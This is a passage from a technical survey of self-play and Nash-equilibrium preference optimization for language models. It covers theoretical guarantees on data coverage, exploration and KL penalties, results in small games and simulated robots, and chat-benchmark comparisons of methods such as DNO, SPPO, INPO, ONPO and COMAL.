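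A scalar reward rules this out. If W, X and Y tie, they have the same reward and must do equally well against Z. Any of them then matches the best policy that the data cover. Z might still beat them all, but the guarantee doesn't include Z. In a game, a policy's results against known responses can't be used to predict its results against an unknown one, and a solution has to do well against both. The theorem supports the conjecture in *REBEL* that general preferences require data on the opponents as well as on the solution.

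### What fixed data can guarantee in a game

Huang and colleagues also give a positive result for a self-play version of their method, Iterative χPO.

1. It fits a preference model to the n labeled comparisons by least squares and never changes it again.
2. It draws m unlabeled pairs of responses from π_ref.
3. In each round, it samples an opponent's response from the current policy and scores the responses in the unlabeled pairs against it with the fitted model. It then fits the next policy to the differences in score, as REBEL does, but with z + log z in place of log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y).
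4. After T rounds, it returns the equal mixture of all the policies.

The extra z comes from the χ² divergence and keeps the policy near the data. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength 0.1, it prevents any response from becoming more than about 11 times as likely as it is under π_ref. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the limit is about 22,000 times.

If unlabeled pairs are plentiful, the duality gap is at most of order

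s(C) + C log(|Π||𝓛|/δ) / √n

for every C ≥ 1, where |Π| and |𝓛| count the candidate policies and preference models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term s(C) compares two opponents of the trained policy: the best of all, and the best of those whose χ² divergence from π_ref is at most C. It is the difference between their payoffs. The guarantee is therefore good when some nearly best opponent stays close to the data. It doesn't require the data to cover every policy. In the two games above, s(C) stays large for some trained policies however large C is, because any opponent that answers Z has an infinite divergence.

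When s(C) is zero, reaching a gap of ε takes about C²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons. Huang and colleagues write C/ε² in their text, but the bound as stated gives C²/ε².

The coverage condition is weaker than *unilateral concentrability*, an earlier requirement that the data cover every pairing of a response from the solution with a response from any other policy. But nobody can check the coverage condition from the data, because s(C) depends on how well uncovered opponents would do. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains every exact update and that the model class contains the true preference function. The prescribed number of rounds approaches n as the unlabeled pool grows, so 20,000 comparisons with a large enough pool would require nearly 20,000 rounds of regression.

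### When the policy never samples the better response

New comparisons could in principle fill such gaps, since Z can be compared as soon as the learner samples it. But *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary self-play may take exponentially long to do so. The counterexample is for INPO, which compares pairs of its own samples and solves the game with a KL penalty of strength τ.

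There are three responses, R, M and S. R always beats M, M always beats S, and R ties with S. The reference policy chooses R and S with probability exp(−1/(4τ)) each, and M otherwise.

The reference policy rarely plays R, but R is still worth finding. Always playing R has a divergence of 1/(4τ) from the reference, so its penalty is exactly 1/4 for any τ. It beats the reference policy almost every time, so its payoff after the penalty is about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a tie. With τ = 0.02, the equilibrium is about 79% R, 3% M and 18% S.

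INPO starts from the reference policy, so at first it sees almost nothing but M.

| Penalty τ | Reference probability of R | Average number of pairs until R or S appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 148 | 37 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 268,000 | 67,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 72 billion | 18 billion |

Until then, every comparison is M against M. The INPO loss depends on the policy only through differences between two responses, and here the two are identical, so every policy has the same loss. In the proof, INPO keeps the reference policy, since it minimizes the loss as well as any other. Gradient training would also keep it, because the gradient is zero. With n pairs per round, the policy makes no progress in T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ if 4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4τ)).

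INPO fails here only because it has no data on R, not because the network is too limited. Nan and colleagues build the policy class from the reference policy, the equilibrium and the sequence of exact updates that leads from the first towards the second, so the class contains every target INPO needs until it is close to the equilibrium. All log-ratios are also bounded.

With exact win rates, the first update would already raise R relative to M, since R's reward is almost 1 and M's is 1/2. In the bound for exact updates, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity, which is 12.5 for τ = 0.02. If a learner has to sample the response first, the number of samples it needs grows with the rarity itself.

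A weaker penalty makes rarer responses worth finding, and the learner can't find them by sampling from the reference policy. But the reference policy in this example changes with τ, so the result doesn't mean that weakening the penalty makes a given task exponentially harder.

### Choosing comparisons on purpose

Nan and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the *explorer*, used only to produce informative responses. Each round has three steps.

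1. **Collect.** ENPO draws pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and adds them to all earlier pairs. It estimates the win rate of every stored response against the current policy by asking the judge about fresh samples.
2. **Update.** It fits the next policy to the mirror-descent target by least squares. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the current policy's own samples, which keeps the step small.
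3. **Explore.** It looks for an alternative policy in the class that agrees with the new policy on the stored pairs but disagrees elsewhere. The next explorer is the policy whose samples show this disagreement most clearly.

In the example, pairs of M and M can't distinguish any two policies, so the third step favors an explorer that often answers R or S. The data then include comparisons in which R beats M, so the learner can raise R's probability.

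The total regret in the game with the penalty is of order √(dT)/τ², up to logarithmic factors, where d measures how often new pairs can still reveal a disagreement that earlier pairs did not. The exponential dependence on 1/τ is gone. ENPO also needs neither a preference model nor a program that solves the game exactly.

The number of comparisons is still enormous. In round t, the algorithm has about t² stored responses and queries the judge about each of them t times, so T rounds take about T⁴/4 comparisons. With τ = 0.02, d = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 600 million rounds and 10³⁴ comparisons, even without its constants. Waiting for R to turn up by chance takes 67,000 pairs. The polynomial count becomes smaller than the exponential one only when τ is below about 0.002, where both are around 10⁵⁰. Nan and colleagues say they did not optimize the batch size. The theorem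 shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much data is needed.

A second version, BENPO, needs far fewer rounds. The sum of its duality gaps over T rounds is of order d log(T)/τ, for a similar measure d, so a gap of 0.1 at τ = 0.02 takes about 500 rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. But BENPO must fit a preference model, solve the fitted game exactly and search all possible responses for those whose estimated preferences are least certain, none of which is feasible for long texts.

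For language models, they replace the explorer's search with DENPO, an approximation that needs less compute, and train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations. At INPO's default step size, DENPO does slightly worse than INPO on a chat benchmark (52.0% against 53.7%). With a step eight times as large and a weaker penalty, DENPO reaches 58.3% and INPO falls to 30.2%, below the untrained model. This is good evidence that DENPO is more stable, but the gain may come from the term that keeps steps small rather than from exploration. The experiment also used a reward model as the judge, and preferences based on its scores can't form cycles.

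### A strong penalty makes exploration unnecessary

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SPPO, prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner needs no explorer in the same regularized game. In each round, their method draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks for one verdict on the pair. It then refits a preference model to all verdicts so far and takes the equilibrium of the fitted game as its next policy. They call this *greedy* because it uses the model's estimates as they are, with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty.

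The proof relies on the form of the equilibrium, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) and then normalizes. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so each response's equilibrium probability is within a factor of exp(1/τ) of its reference probability. This holds for every preference function the learner might fit, so samples from the reference policy cover all the possible equilibria to within that factor. A response that the reference never gives, like Z in the two games, also has zero probability at equilibrium.

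The penalty also reduces the loss from a wrong estimate by making it proportional to the squared error, as in Hong and colleagues' result for fixed rewards. The squared error falls roughly as 1/n with n comparisons. Total regret therefore grows as log T, rather than √T as in earlier work, and reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε².

However, the counterexample still applies to greedy sampling. The regret bound for greedy sampling contains the factor exp(1/τ), which is larger than the exp(1/(4τ)) samples the learner needs to find R. The two results describe different limits. When τ is fixed, the reference policy eventually produces R and greedy learning succeeds, but if the number of samples is fixed while τ shrinks, the learner never finds R.

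| Penalty τ | exp(1/τ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

With τ = 1, exploration is hardly necessary, but there is also little to learn, because the solution stays close to the reference. In the running example with a uniform reference, the solution is about 32% A, 35% B and 33% C. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with τ = 1 and six possible responses, and found greedy sampling slightly worse than methods that explore. Nan and colleagues set τ to 0.0025 or less for their language models, which makes exp(1/τ) a number with at least 174 digits.

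The exponential factor is a worst case. If the win rates against the equilibrium differ by at most 0.1, the largest possible ratio is exp(0.1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.01. Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor.

### When known features determine every comparison

A learner can also avoid the exponential if comparisons of some responses reveal how others would do. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), and that

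P(y ≻ y') = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y') ).

Here σ is the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so swapping the responses reverses the preference. With two features, the simplest such matrix makes the expression inside σ equal to φ₁(y)φ₂(y') − φ₂(y)φ₁(y'). If φ₂ is always 1, this expression is the difference of two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the features instead place the responses around a circle, each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it, and preferences form cycles.

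Once the learner knows Θ, it can predict every comparison, including those with responses it has never sampled. To estimate Θ, it needs comparisons that vary in every direction of the feature space. Lee and colleagues assume that it has an *exploration policy* whose samples vary in this way, and they write C_min for the variation in the weakest direction. One player follows the greedy equilibrium of the fitted game, while the other draws from the exploration policy. Up to logarithms and constants that depend on σ, the total regret is at most the smaller of

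d⁴ / (τ C_min) and d² √(T / C_min).

The penalty now enters the first bound as 1/τ instead of exp(1/τ). The second bound doesn't depend on τ, so it remains useful as the penalty goes to zero. Lee and colleagues' proof also works for any strongly convex penalty, including KL divergence.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about exploration. Suppose R, M and S each have a separate feature. A uniform exploration policy has C_min = 1/3 and finds R within a few draws. If the learner explores with the reference policy instead, C_min is exp(−1/(4τ)), and the exponential factor returns through 1/C_min. This may be why Nan and colleagues list the result among those with an exponential factor, although the theorem has no explicit one.

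The number of features is another obstacle for language models. C_min is at most 1/d, so d⁴/C_min is at least d⁵. With 4,096 features, a typical size for a model's internal representation of a text, d⁵ is about 10¹⁸. The features must also make the formula exact, and nobody knows in advance which ones would.

### Training the preference model once

Collecting comparisons throughout training is expensive, so developers often train a preference model once and use it to judge responses in every round, as in the SPPO experiments, which used PairRM. Results differ on when this is safe.

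| Result | When the learner fits the preference model | What makes this sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative χPO | Once, before training | A nearly best opponent lies close to the data |
| Greedy sampling, fixed data | Once, before training | Strong KL penalty; data cover pairs from the reference policy |
| Greedy sampling, new data | Again after every verdict | Strong KL penalty |
| Bilinear preferences, greedy | Again in every round | Known features and an exploration policy |
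| Bilinear preferences, explore first | Once, after an exploration phase | The same |
| ENPO | Never | The judge answers new questions in every round |

Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed data is the most encouraging in form. A model fitted once to pairs from the reference policy is enough, and the number of comparisons grows only as 1/ε. But the required number also contains the factor

(8/τ) [ exp(2/τ) + (4/τ²) exp(8/τ) ],

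which is about 95,000 for τ = 1 and 2.3 billion for τ = 0.5. The theorem therefore supports a fixed model only when the trained policy stays very close to the reference.

Lee and colleagues' second algorithm also fits its model only once. It compares samples from the exploration policy for a number of rounds, fits Θ, solves the game and keeps the resulting policy from then on. Doubling the number of exploratory comparisons halves the gap. A fixed model works here because the features let it apply what it has learned to new responses. If the features miss something that affects the judge's preferences, more comparisons won't correct the model.

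Huang and colleagues have two results on the limits of self-play without a strong penalty or known features. First, iterative χPO can run self-play on a fixed model, but only with a penalty that keeps the policy near the data, and the resulting policy may still lose to opponents the data don't cover. Second, their impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can remove that risk in general. More rounds of self-play don't help, because they only bring the policy closer to the equilibrium of the fitted game, which includes the model's errors.

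ENPO avoids the problem only if its judge is accurate on new responses. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, the judge is a model trained beforehand and then held fixed. Exploration can then find that model's equilibrium faster, but it can't correct the model. It may even make matters worse, because it favors responses that the policy rarely gives. Those responses may also be rare in the judge's training data, and its judgments of them are likely to be the least reliable.

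## Does self-play find the right policy where the right answer can be checked?

In a small game or a simulated task, researchers can write the preference function as a formula. The judge then makes no mistakes except those the researchers add on purpose, and they can compute the right policy or at least recognize it. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO this way in 2024, and several later papers on convergence also include small games.

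### The baseline in SPO's tests

Most of SPO's tests compare it with training on a learned reward model. Both methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy network size, and differ only in how they reward a trajectory. SPO uses the trajectory's win rate against recent trajectories, while the baseline uses its score under a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

Developers usually train a reward model once and then freeze it. Swamy and colleagues instead kept querying the judge and updating the reward model throughout training, which makes it a stronger baseline. When they froze it partway through, its performance consistently fell. However, they left out some known improvements, such as averaging several reward models.

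In the tests with a true reward, SPO made 1 million calls to the judge and the baseline made 2.5 million. SPO compared each trajectory with 100 others, so its million calls cover only 10,000 trajectories. Neither method had to limit its comparisons because the judge was a formula, but a person taking ten seconds per comparison would need about 2,800 hours to make SPO's million. The learning curves are plotted against simulation steps, not comparisons, so they don't show how either method would do with a fixed amount of human feedback.

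### Cycles over three options

The simplest test has three options and three groups of raters, each of which cares about only one pair. The running example fits this pattern if 20% of raters care only about A versus B and prefer A, 40% care only about B versus C and prefer B, and 40% care only about C versus A and prefer C. If each group chooses at random on the other two pairs, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. The minimax winner picks each option with probability equal to the share of raters who care only about the other two, so it is again 40% A, 40% B and 20% C.

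Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups and trained a small network with PPO for 50 million steps on each game. SPO's choices, averaged over the whole run, came very close to the computed minimax winner in every game. The baseline typically settled on one option. The theorem covers only this average, so we can't tell from this result whether the final policy was good.

The baseline refits its reward model to the current policy's samples, so its reward changes with the policy, much as SPO's does. The fact that no fixed score can express a cycle therefore doesn't fully explain the baseline's failure. Swamy and colleagues say that such a method might find the minimax winner on average. In their trials, refitting less often or using a smaller bonus for random behavior made the policy settle early on an arbitrary option, while refitting more often made training unstable. They ended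 up refitting every 16 policy updates, with a bonus 100 times as large as SPO's. The result is good evidence that continual reward modeling is hard to tune when preferences cycle, but it doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

### A simulated robot with circular preferences

Ant is a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The judge's verdict depends only on the robot's final position. Direction counts for 70% of the verdict, and a trajectory loses on direction to any other that finishes within 45° ahead of it around the circle. Distance from the starting point counts for the other 30%, up to a threshold of 10 units. No direction is best, because one slightly further around the circle always beats it. Swamy and colleagues couldn't compute the exact solution, but by symmetry it should spread evenly over all directions and keep away from the center.

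In all ten training runs, the robot's end point repeatedly swept around a circle of radius 10. Over a whole run, the robot covered every direction, which matches the solution on average.

The circles also show that the policy itself did not converge. At any one stage, the robot seems to have headed mostly in one direction. An opponent that ended slightly ahead of it, at the same distance, would win about 85% of comparisons if we count equal distances as a tie. The single policy that SPO's practical version returns would therefore be easy to beat. Swamy and colleagues show no baseline for this task, so the experiment tests whether SPO behaves as the theory predicts, not whether it does better than a reward model.

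### Tasks with a true reward

The remaining tests use DMControl, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. In the first version, the judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher true reward. This should suit the baseline, since a score for each step can account for every preference. SPO still learned at least as fast. Swamy and colleagues connect this result to their theorem on faster convergence when one policy clearly wins. The connection is loose, because the theorem's bound grows with the number of policies, which makes it uninformative for a neural network.

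In the second version, Swamy and colleagues flipped each verdict with a fixed probability. SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, so the abstract overstates the result when it calls SPO robust to stochastic preferences. Random flips don't change which policy is best, so the problem is slower learning. A reward model averages the noise over all the comparisons it was trained on, while SPO averages it over only 100 comparisons per trajectory, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 in the win rate. They suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap, but they didn't test this.

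In the third version, the goal is to earn as much reward as possible while earning no more than r_max in the last quarter of the episode. A policy that earns reward at a steady rate can collect at most 4r_max within this limit. To exceed that total, a policy has to earn quickly at first and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded 4r_max, while the baseline often struggled to.

The baseline's reward model scores each step from only the current state and action, so its scores can't depend on whether a step is early or late unless the state indicates the time. SPO's judge is given the whole trajectory. But the preference as described contains no cycle, and a reward model that scored whole trajectories could represent it. The test is therefore evidence against scoring step by step, but it doesn't show a problem with scores in general.

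### Which methods converge in exact games

The question in the later papers is whether the final policy converges. Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on a three-way cycle whose equilibrium gives the options probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. They started every method at 20%, 50% and 30%, where the duality gap is 0.28.

Only COMAL reached the equilibrium. In the plot that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, its gap fell to about 10⁻¹¹ within some 4,000 iterations, while mirror descent was still circling after the same number. SPPO followed almost the same path as mirror descent, as expected when steps are small and SPPO's approximate constant is accurate. Iterated DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single option nearly every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because each round of DPO ends close to a pure policy, and the next round's data then favor the option that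 beats it.

They ran the same game with sampled comparisons, but used enough samples per iteration that COMAL performed as it had with exact win rates. This experiment checks that the losses produce the intended updates, but not how noise affects the methods.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed MPO, used Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, as a test. Standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly when judged by their final policy. The players in Kuhn poker have different roles, so the test concerns zero-sum games in general, not the symmetric games in which SPO can use one player. In a separate illustration, a stronger penalty made magnetic mirror descent converge faster, but to a point further from the original equilibrium.

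Zhou and colleagues generated random games with ten options, drew each win rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and added a KL penalty of strength τ. All methods stored one number per option and received exact win rates. EGPO's gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as its theorem predicts. The table gives their settings and what the proven rate implies for each.

| Penalty τ | Learning rate η | Rounds to cut the divergence tenfold |
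|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 11,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 11.5 million |

For ten options and τ = 0.1, the theorem requires a learning rate below 0.048. EGPO converged at about twice that rate, so the limit is probably stricter than necessary. This is encouraging because the proven limit would rule out any practical learning rate when the options are texts.

Nash-MD also converged at a linear rate, but its gap levelled off at a higher value. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation of the known bound for Nash-MD, which levels off when the step size is constant. The large weight they gave the reference policy in the opponent could also explain it, because it shifts the point the method converges to. They fixed this weight at 0.125, whereas the theory prescribes ητ, which is 0.0002 in the middle row of the table.

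The result most relevant to language models concerns how the algorithm chooses which responses to compare. EGPO draws pairs uniformly from all options. A variant called Online IPO 2 draws them from the current policy, so common responses get more updates, as they do in GRPO. This variant failed to converge at a linear rate even with exact win rates. Drawing uniformly from all possible texts isn't practical, since almost all of them are gibberish. For language models, Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the policy with extra randomness, which the theorem doesn't cover.

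### Noise and neural networks

With noisy win rates, EGPO's theorem guarantees convergence only down to a floor. The divergence from the solution stays below

4σ² ln(3N) / τ

in the long run, where N is the number of options and σ² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. If each estimate averages n yes-or-no verdicts, σ² is at most 1/(4n). For ten options, τ = 0.01 and n = 100, the floor is 3.4. That is no guarantee at all in practice, since even the uniform policy is within ln 10, or 2.3, of every other policy. Lowering the floor to 0.01 would take about 34,000 verdicts per option in every update. When Zhou and colleagues estimated each update from 100 samples, they used a learning rate of 0.0002 at this penalty, a hundredth of the rate in the exact runs.

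The neural-network game came closest to realistic training. It has 100 options, and the preferences among them depend on four random numbers that stand in for a prompt. Tiapkin and colleagues set the penalty to 0.01 and tuned each method's learning rate. Nash Prox did best, EGPO's look-ahead step failed to stabilize training, and Online DPO diverged. Nash Prox worked better when its extra reference model followed the policy gradually than when that model was reset to the current policy at intervals.

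Exploitability can rise while a policy is getting closer to the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, two policies equally close to the equilibrium can differ by a factor of two in exploitability, depending on the direction in which they deviate. The exploitability of a policy that spirals slowly inwards will therefore rise and fall. Tiapkin and colleagues go too far when they see such ups and downs in the other methods' exploitability as direct evidence that self-play needs a strong enough penalty to converge.

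In their own rock-paper-scissors test, with a penalty of 0.01 and exact gradients, exploitability went up and down for all three methods, including EGPO, whose final policy provably converges at suitable step sizes. EGPO was steadier than Nash Prox early in training but less steady later.

### From small games to language models

When every option has its own parameter and the win rates are exact, the theorems already determine most of the results. These runs mainly confirm that the code follows the theory and that circling appears within a practical number of rounds. The runs with networks are more informative because the theorems don't fully cover them. In the three-option games, PPO with a network still found the minimax winner on average. With 100 options and varying contexts, a method with a proven rate for exact updates lost its advantage.

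Training a language model differs from both cases in scale and in how often each choice is sampled. A run of 50 million steps on three options samples each one many times, whereas a language model may be trained on a prompt only once, with a handful of sampled responses. Only the game with contexts requires any generalization from one prompt to another, and its contexts come from a simple distribution that the training data cover well.

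None of these games includes a learned judge either. The formula that decides each comparison also defines the right answer, so a method can't score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. A small game could also test whether self-play exploits such mistakes, by fitting a preference model to a limited set of comparisons, running self-play against the model, and measuring exploitability under the true formula. Swamy and colleagues describe the first two steps as a way to use SPO with fixed data, but leave them out of their experiments.

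## Does self-play produce better language models, and is the game the reason?

Language models trained by self-play score much higher on chat benchmarks than the models they started from, but it is less clear that the preference game causes the improvement. These methods also draw fresh samples from the current policy, rely on a particular judge and loss, and sometimes add answers from a stronger model. Any of these could raise the scores on its own.

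### The results of 2024

Most of the papers report scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. This judge tends to favor longer answers, so researchers usually report a *length-controlled* win rate. They fit a regression that predicts the verdicts from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then use it to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. According to Rosset and colleagues, this adjustment raises the correlation with the human rankings of Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. AlpacaEval percentages below are length-controlled unless called raw.

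Wu and colleagues trained two models with SPPO for three iterations, using the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM as the judge. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score rose from 17.1% to 28.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 22.9% to 38.8%. Selecting answers with PairRM produced part of Mistral's gain without any training. The original model scored 22.5% when Wu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one PairRM ranked highest.

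DNO's headline result, a rise from 7% to 33% for a model with 7 billion parameters, compares a raw win rate with a length-controlled one. With length control at both ends, the rise is from 10.8% to 33.1%. Rosset and colleagues used six iterations and about 600,000 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the source of the teacher's answers. The starting model was also a little undertrained, since two more passes of ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have brought it to 15.9%. In a smaller run on the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public collection, DNO reached 22.6%, compared with 19.5% for offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers.

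The gains didn't extend to every benchmark. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the large DNO run raised the score only from 6.88 to 6.97. In the smaller run, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. SPPO barely changed Mistral's math accuracy (41.9% before, 42.7% after), whereas iterated DPO lowered it to 32.3%.

### A re-implementation of DNO

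In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO-Prct, the practical version of DNO. They ran the experiments in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote one teacher answer per prompt and rated it alongside five samples from the policy. Three iterations took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, mostly on four GPUs.

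They evaluated the models on the AlpacaEval prompts, but with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

| | Llama: length-controlled | Llama: raw | Llama: characters per answer | Mistral: length-controlled | Mistral: raw | Mistral: characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Iteration 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
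| Iteration 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
| Iteration 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |

The method therefore works on models other than the one its inventors used. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, Llama's win rate also rose, from 49.6% to 70.2%, and Mistral's rose from 18.4% to 38.2%, although Mistral did not improve after the second iteration.

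By this measure, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 41.4%. It nearly tied with GPT-4o, winning 388 comparisons and losing 416. These results don't establish that the small model had caught up with either. Tsai and colleagues point out that SimPO, which doesn't involve a game, also lifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama above a 70-billion one on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard (44.7% against 34.4%).

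The rating step doesn't need a proprietary model. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the judge during training, Llama reached 40.1% and made 62% of the gain it had made with GPT-4o as the judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, Mistral reached 16.3% and made 82% of its gain with GPT-4o. But nobody recorded which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs, so they don't show that the whole procedure works without GPT-4o.

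### Which parts of DNO matter

Tsai and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time, always on Llama. The full procedure scored slightly lower in this series than in the main run.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| One sample per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
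| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer is better | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Teacher's answer always marked as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The last variant started from a different checkpoint. A run from that checkpoint that included the earlier pairs scored 44.9%, so leaving them out lowered the score by about 10 points.

The row with one sample per prompt is the most informative about self-play. Each prompt then has only one answer from the policy and one from the teacher, so the policy is never compared with itself, yet the model did as well as with the full procedure. Without teacher answers, every pair consists of two of the policy's own samples, as in the theory, and the score was 7 points lower. For DNO-Prct, then, a strong fixed opponent seems at least as useful as self-play.

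But that conclusion depends on the length adjustment. The raw win rates of these two variants, 39.7% and 40.9%, do not clearly differ. Oddly, the adjustment raised the score of the one-sample run by 5 points and lowered the score of the run that always favored the teacher by 7, even though the two runs' answers had almost the same average length. Tsai and colleagues say they haven't validated the adjustment for answers as long as those of the full procedure.

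Other choices had little effect. The score varied by 2.1 points when the number of samples per prompt ranged from one to seven. Requiring a margin of five rating points instead of one cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, and the score rose from 36.6% to 38.1%. A modest number of pairs with clearly different ratings was apparently enough, at least in that series, which limited every run to 2,000 training steps per iteration.

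Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Tsai and colleagues found that the choice between two optimizer learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, as large as most of the changes in the table. Their runs of SPPO and online DPO, which they tuned only lightly, ended below the untrained model. They draw no conclusions about those methods. They evaluated individual checkpoints, not the mixture of policies that the theorem covers.

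### Methods compared under the same judge

The experiments with INPO come closest to separating the effect of the method from the effect of the judge. Zhang and colleagues started all runs from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained for three iterations. The judge was either a reward model, which scores each answer, or a pairwise model, which compares two answers directly. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

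| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterated DPO | Scores | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterated DPO | Pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Scores | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% |

A judge that compares scores can't produce cyclic preferences, so solving the game and maximizing the reward lead to the same policy (apart from the KL penalty). INPO still beats iterated DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard with this judge, so most of its advantage must come from something other than the ability to handle cycles.

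If preference cycles mattered, INPO's lead should grow with the pairwise judge, which can represent them. The lead grows to 14.1 points on AlpacaEval but shrinks to 8.2 on Arena-Hard.

The KL penalty explains little of the lead either, since INPO without it still reached 41.6% with the pairwise judge. Without the penalty, INPO is essentially the loss of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) applied repeatedly to fresh samples. Like INPO's loss, the IPO loss has a fixed target, which the DPO loss lacks. But it isn't reliably better than DPO's. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral and PairRM, iterated IPO finished at 20.1% and iterated DPO at 22.3%. Which loss does better seems to depend on the model, the judge and the tuning.

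Tuning also affects the comparison between SPPO and DPO. SPPO's 28.5% is 6 points above the iterated DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained, but only 2 points above a public model that the company Snorkel trained by iterated DPO with the same starting model, prompts and judge.

Zhang and colleagues later compared ONPO, the optimistic method, with three others, using the same pairwise judge for all of them.

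| Method | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

They see this as consistent with ONPO's faster convergence rate, but the theorem can hardly explain it. The theorem covers only the average policy, and it bounds the duality gap after T rounds by 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any opponent from the starting model. Even if we count only opponents with a divergence of up to 4.6, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible gap, until the ninth round. Runs of this kind often last only three rounds.

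A simpler explanation for ONPO's lead is that it trains on each batch twice. In exact form, its final policy counts the last round's rewards double, so three rounds amount to four steps. An INPO run with one extra step would test this. ONPO stayed ahead of the other methods on Mistral when Zhang and colleagues varied η by a factor of three, which counts against this explanation.

The two tables also give an idea of how much such scores vary. SPPO with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and the same pairwise judge scores 32.8% in the first table and 38.5% in the second, where the prompts were different. This 5.7-point difference is larger than ONPO's lead over INPO on Llama.

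*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, reports an earlier comparison on summarization in which a model trained with Munos and colleagues' method won 59.8% of the time against the same model trained the ordinary way, on a learned reward. That is a real advantage, but the two pipelines differ in both the judge and the objective, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

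### Does convergence to the equilibrium help?

COMAL should be the best test of whether the equilibrium itself helps, because it converges in exact games where the other methods cycle. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations and used the same judge for training and the final comparisons. On Llama, COMAL beat iterated IPO in 60.3% of comparisons and INPO in 64.2%. On Qwen, its win rates were 56.9% and 57.9%.

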